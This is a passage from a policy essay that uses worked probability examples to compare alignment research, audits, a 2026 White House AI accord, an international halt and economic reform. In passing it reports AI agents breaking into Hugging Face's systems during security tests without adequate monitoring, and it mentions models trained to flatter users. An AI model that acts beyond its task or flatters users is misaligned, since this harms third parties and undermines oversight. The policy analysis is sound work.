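That is a gain of 0.192, whereas the two separate gains add up to 0.16. The law does more good when a method to enforce is more likely to exist, and the research does more good when companies are more likely to use its findings.

The better investment depends on which probability is lower. These are the results of adding 0.1 to one or the other, with the third probability still at 0.8:

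| | Chance of a good outcome | After more research | After more pressure to use the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even case: a method exists 0.5, developers use it 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Hard engineering: exists 0.1, used 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Idle tools: exists 0.9, used 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The last row resembles the situation with coal power, and the middle row is closer to MIRI's view of superintelligence. Two people who fully agree about how companies behave could still recommend different programmes because they disagree about the engineering.

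So far the example has treated the probabilities as independent, which they aren't. Companies are more likely to use a cheap method than an expensive one. Suppose the 0.5 chance of finding a method consists of a 0.2 chance of a cheap one and a 0.3 chance of an expensive one, and that developers would use the cheap one with probability 0.8 and the expensive one with probability 0.3. The chance that a method exists and developers use it is then

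0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25,

the same as before. Now suppose that research makes any method cheap without making it more likely that one exists. The figure rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance of a good outcome rises from 0.20 to 0.32. This is more than the law achieved, and nobody had to pass one. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* describes the same hope in climate policy. If clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it, and diplomats will have no burden left to argue over.

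Cheap safety measures can also encourage people to take more risks. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully than drivers without them and had about as many accidents. If a cheap alignment method led companies to put AI in charge of more things sooner, the third probability might fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The chance of a good outcome would then be 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, which would cancel the gain from the alignment method.

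Politics can also influence research, as when DuPont resumed its search for substitutes because it expected regulation. A law that requires a safeguard nobody has perfected gives companies a reason to perfect it.

There is a further route to safety, which is not to build the system. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments halt development, and a halt would turn out well nine times in ten. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

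0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.27,

nearly as good as the successful research programme. But if the chance of a good outcome without a halt were 0.80, the same possibility of a halt would raise it only to 0.81. Much of the disagreement about a halt is really about that starting figure. The calculation also treats a successful halt as just as good as successful AI, and someone with a disease that AI might have cured would not agree.

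### What the programmes would do

| Programme | How it would reduce the danger | How soon | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Makes an alignment method more likely or cheaper | Under way | May not work on much more capable AI |
| Audits and binding rules | Make developers use the safeguards they have | Months to years | Auditors need something they can measure |
| White House accord | Asks companies to promise similar safeguards | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody can enforce it |
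| International halt | Stops anyone from building the most dangerous systems | Quickly, once governments agree | The United States and China would both have to agree |
| Post-growth roadmap | Changes who owns AI and what the economy rewards | A few parts soon, most over decades | Needs a broad and lasting majority |
| Incentive reform without a slowdown | Makes companies bear more costs and share more gains | Years | Hardly touches misaligned agents |

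An auditor can be useful without solving alignment. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor could have asked OpenAI whether it was monitoring its agents during security tests, and an honest answer would have revealed the gap in monitoring. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that American states have begun to require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent evaluation.

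Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution, and many auditors reported figures just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less, even though they had the same owners and the same need to make a profit as before.

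The White House Accord on Super Intelligence lacks most of these protections. President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models and prevent them from hacking, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method.

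The accord is still useful because it took effect without a vote in Congress and gives journalists and investors a list of promises to check. A company that wanted to be careful but feared being alone can also now point to five others. But companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in 2023, and those didn't prevent the Hugging Face incident. Crowell & Moring note that the new accord suggests turning its steps into law only "over time". They also warn that the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

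A halt would require much less change than degrowth, though people often dismiss both as politically impossible. It would restrict a few companies and their supply of specialised chips, while the rest of the economy carried on. Governments can also move quickly on a narrow problem. They adopted the Montreal Protocol little more than two years after scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985. But nobody expected a military advantage from refrigerants, whereas governments hope AI will bring both wealth and military power, and the American president recently rejected even a slowdown. Governments could carry out a halt quickly, but they seem unlikely to agree to one soon.

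O'Neill and colleagues want to change much more than AI development, but they don't give a timetable. For people who lose their work to AI, they propose guaranteed jobs, shorter hours and either a basic income or free public services. They would reduce inequality with progressive taxes and limits on income and wealth. They suggest turning the leading AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies with collective ownership, and perhaps developing AI in an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

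Most of these policies deal with what AI does to society. A job guarantee would help a translator whose clients had switched to a chatbot, but it wouldn't make an agent less likely to break into another company's computers. The roadmap's most relevant proposal for misalignment is to favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use for particular problems, over agents that act on their own. O'Neill and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. A system that took no actions couldn't attack Hugging Face, although people might still act on its bad advice. Building such systems instead of agents is mainly an engineering choice, but it would probably need legal backing because customers pay for agents that get things done.

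In another part of the roadmap, O'Neill and colleagues suggest limiting data centres' energy use or computing power to protect the environment. This might slow the race as a side effect. Developers have relied on ever more computing power to train more capable models, so a strict limit would hold them back, at least until they found more efficient methods.

One of the roadmap's larger hopes depends on solving alignment first. Critics of socialism have long argued that planners can't do the calculations an economy requires. O'Neill and colleagues reply that AGI might be able to, which could make a new form of democratic socialism practical. But a society would need to trust the AI before letting it work out what everybody needed, so this economic change, which is meant to make AI safe, would itself require safe AI.

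In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the American security expert Bruce Schneier proposes reforming the incentives around AI without slowing AI down. He imagines an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend that time with patients, or managers could use the same software to give the doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. Schneier wants companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, governments to tax and redistribute the profits, regulators to enforce antitrust law, and company directors to have a legal duty to people beyond their majority shareholders.

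These reforms suit the doctor's case well but the case of the runaway agents badly, because an engineer at a heavily taxed company with public-spirited directors would still have to work out how to keep an agent within its task. Strict antitrust enforcement could even add competitors to the race. Schneier's principle that companies should pay for the harm they do could be extended to damage by their agents. That would give developers a direct reason to prevent break-ins, but it would have little effect on a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

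He also separates the two kinds of problem less cleanly than his title suggests. He lists flattery among the technological problems, then explains that developers choose to train models that please users. If he is right, engineers already know part of the remedy but companies don't prioritize it, so the problem belongs partly on his other list.

Schneier rejects pauses on AI research, bans on new data centres and government screening of the most advanced models because he thinks they ignore the larger social problems. He adds that China's success with open models shows that keeping AI secret or pledging to scale back is futile. This is a reasonable argument against one country slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that includes China and lets each side inspect the other.

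### If there is little time

Some people who accept much of the criticism of capitalism object that changing the economy would take too long. O'Neill and colleagues report that in April 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus predicted the first general AI system for 2032. In 2020 it had predicted 2062. They also cite a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The two forecasts concern different things, but the kinds of politics possible within 6 years are very different from those possible within 21.

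Changing who owns an economy has usually been slow. In 1976 Swedish trade unions backed a plan to transfer company shares gradually to funds under workers' control. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a later government abolished it less than ten years later. This happened even though Sweden's strong unions and long tradition of social democracy made it a fairly favourable place to try.

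Economies can change faster in an emergency. American factories stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government changed what the factories made but left them in private hands. A serious AI disaster might produce similar urgency, if people were still able to respond.

An example shows how much the date matters. Suppose a law on audits takes 3 years to pass and cuts the risk from very capable AI by 30 per cent, while an economic transformation takes 15 years and cuts it by 80 per cent. Neither does any good if it comes too late. If the AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the period shown, the expected cuts in risk are:

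| When very capable AI arrives | Law on audits | Economic transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Within the next 10 years | 21% | 0% |
| Within the next 20 years | 25.5% | 20% |
| Between 10 and 20 years from now | 30% | 40% |

The argument from timelines therefore rules out transforming social and economic relations as the main plan if the AI will arrive within ten years, but is weak otherwise. Since nobody knows when it will arrive, a sensible government would start with measures that take a few years. It could also begin slower reforms, as long as they didn't lose it the votes it needed for the quicker measures.

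Defenders of the social explanation can fairly reply that technical work done during a race may go unused. Suppose researchers invent a safeguard that takes three months to apply, and a company is six weeks ahead of its nearest rival. The company would lose its lead if it used the safeguard. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows how far ahead it is takes only as much care as its lead allows. The pauses and the shelved release of 2026 show that companies sometimes accept a delay, but their longest pauses lasted weeks.

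This reply counts against relying on research alone. But it doesn't show that the economy has to change first, because a rule requiring every company to apply the safeguard would remove the disadvantage of using it. The rule would have to cover foreign rivals too, or companies would keep citing them as a reason to hurry.

Hope for a future technology can also become an excuse to wait. Since 1992 governments have put their hopes for the climate in better efficiency, carbon capture and eventually removing carbon dioxide from the air, while global emissions have kept rising. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to AI alignment, which may never come, could similarly delay measures that people already need.

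Short timelines count against alignment research as well as economic reform. If Sarewitz and Nelson's rules correctly class the alignment of superintelligence as a long-term problem, researchers who expect superintelligence within ten years can't count on aligning it in time. They have the strongest reason to support measures that delay it. In the table, a ten-year delay moves the world from the top row to the bottom one, where the slow transformation does more good than the quick law. The delay would also give alignment researchers ten more years.
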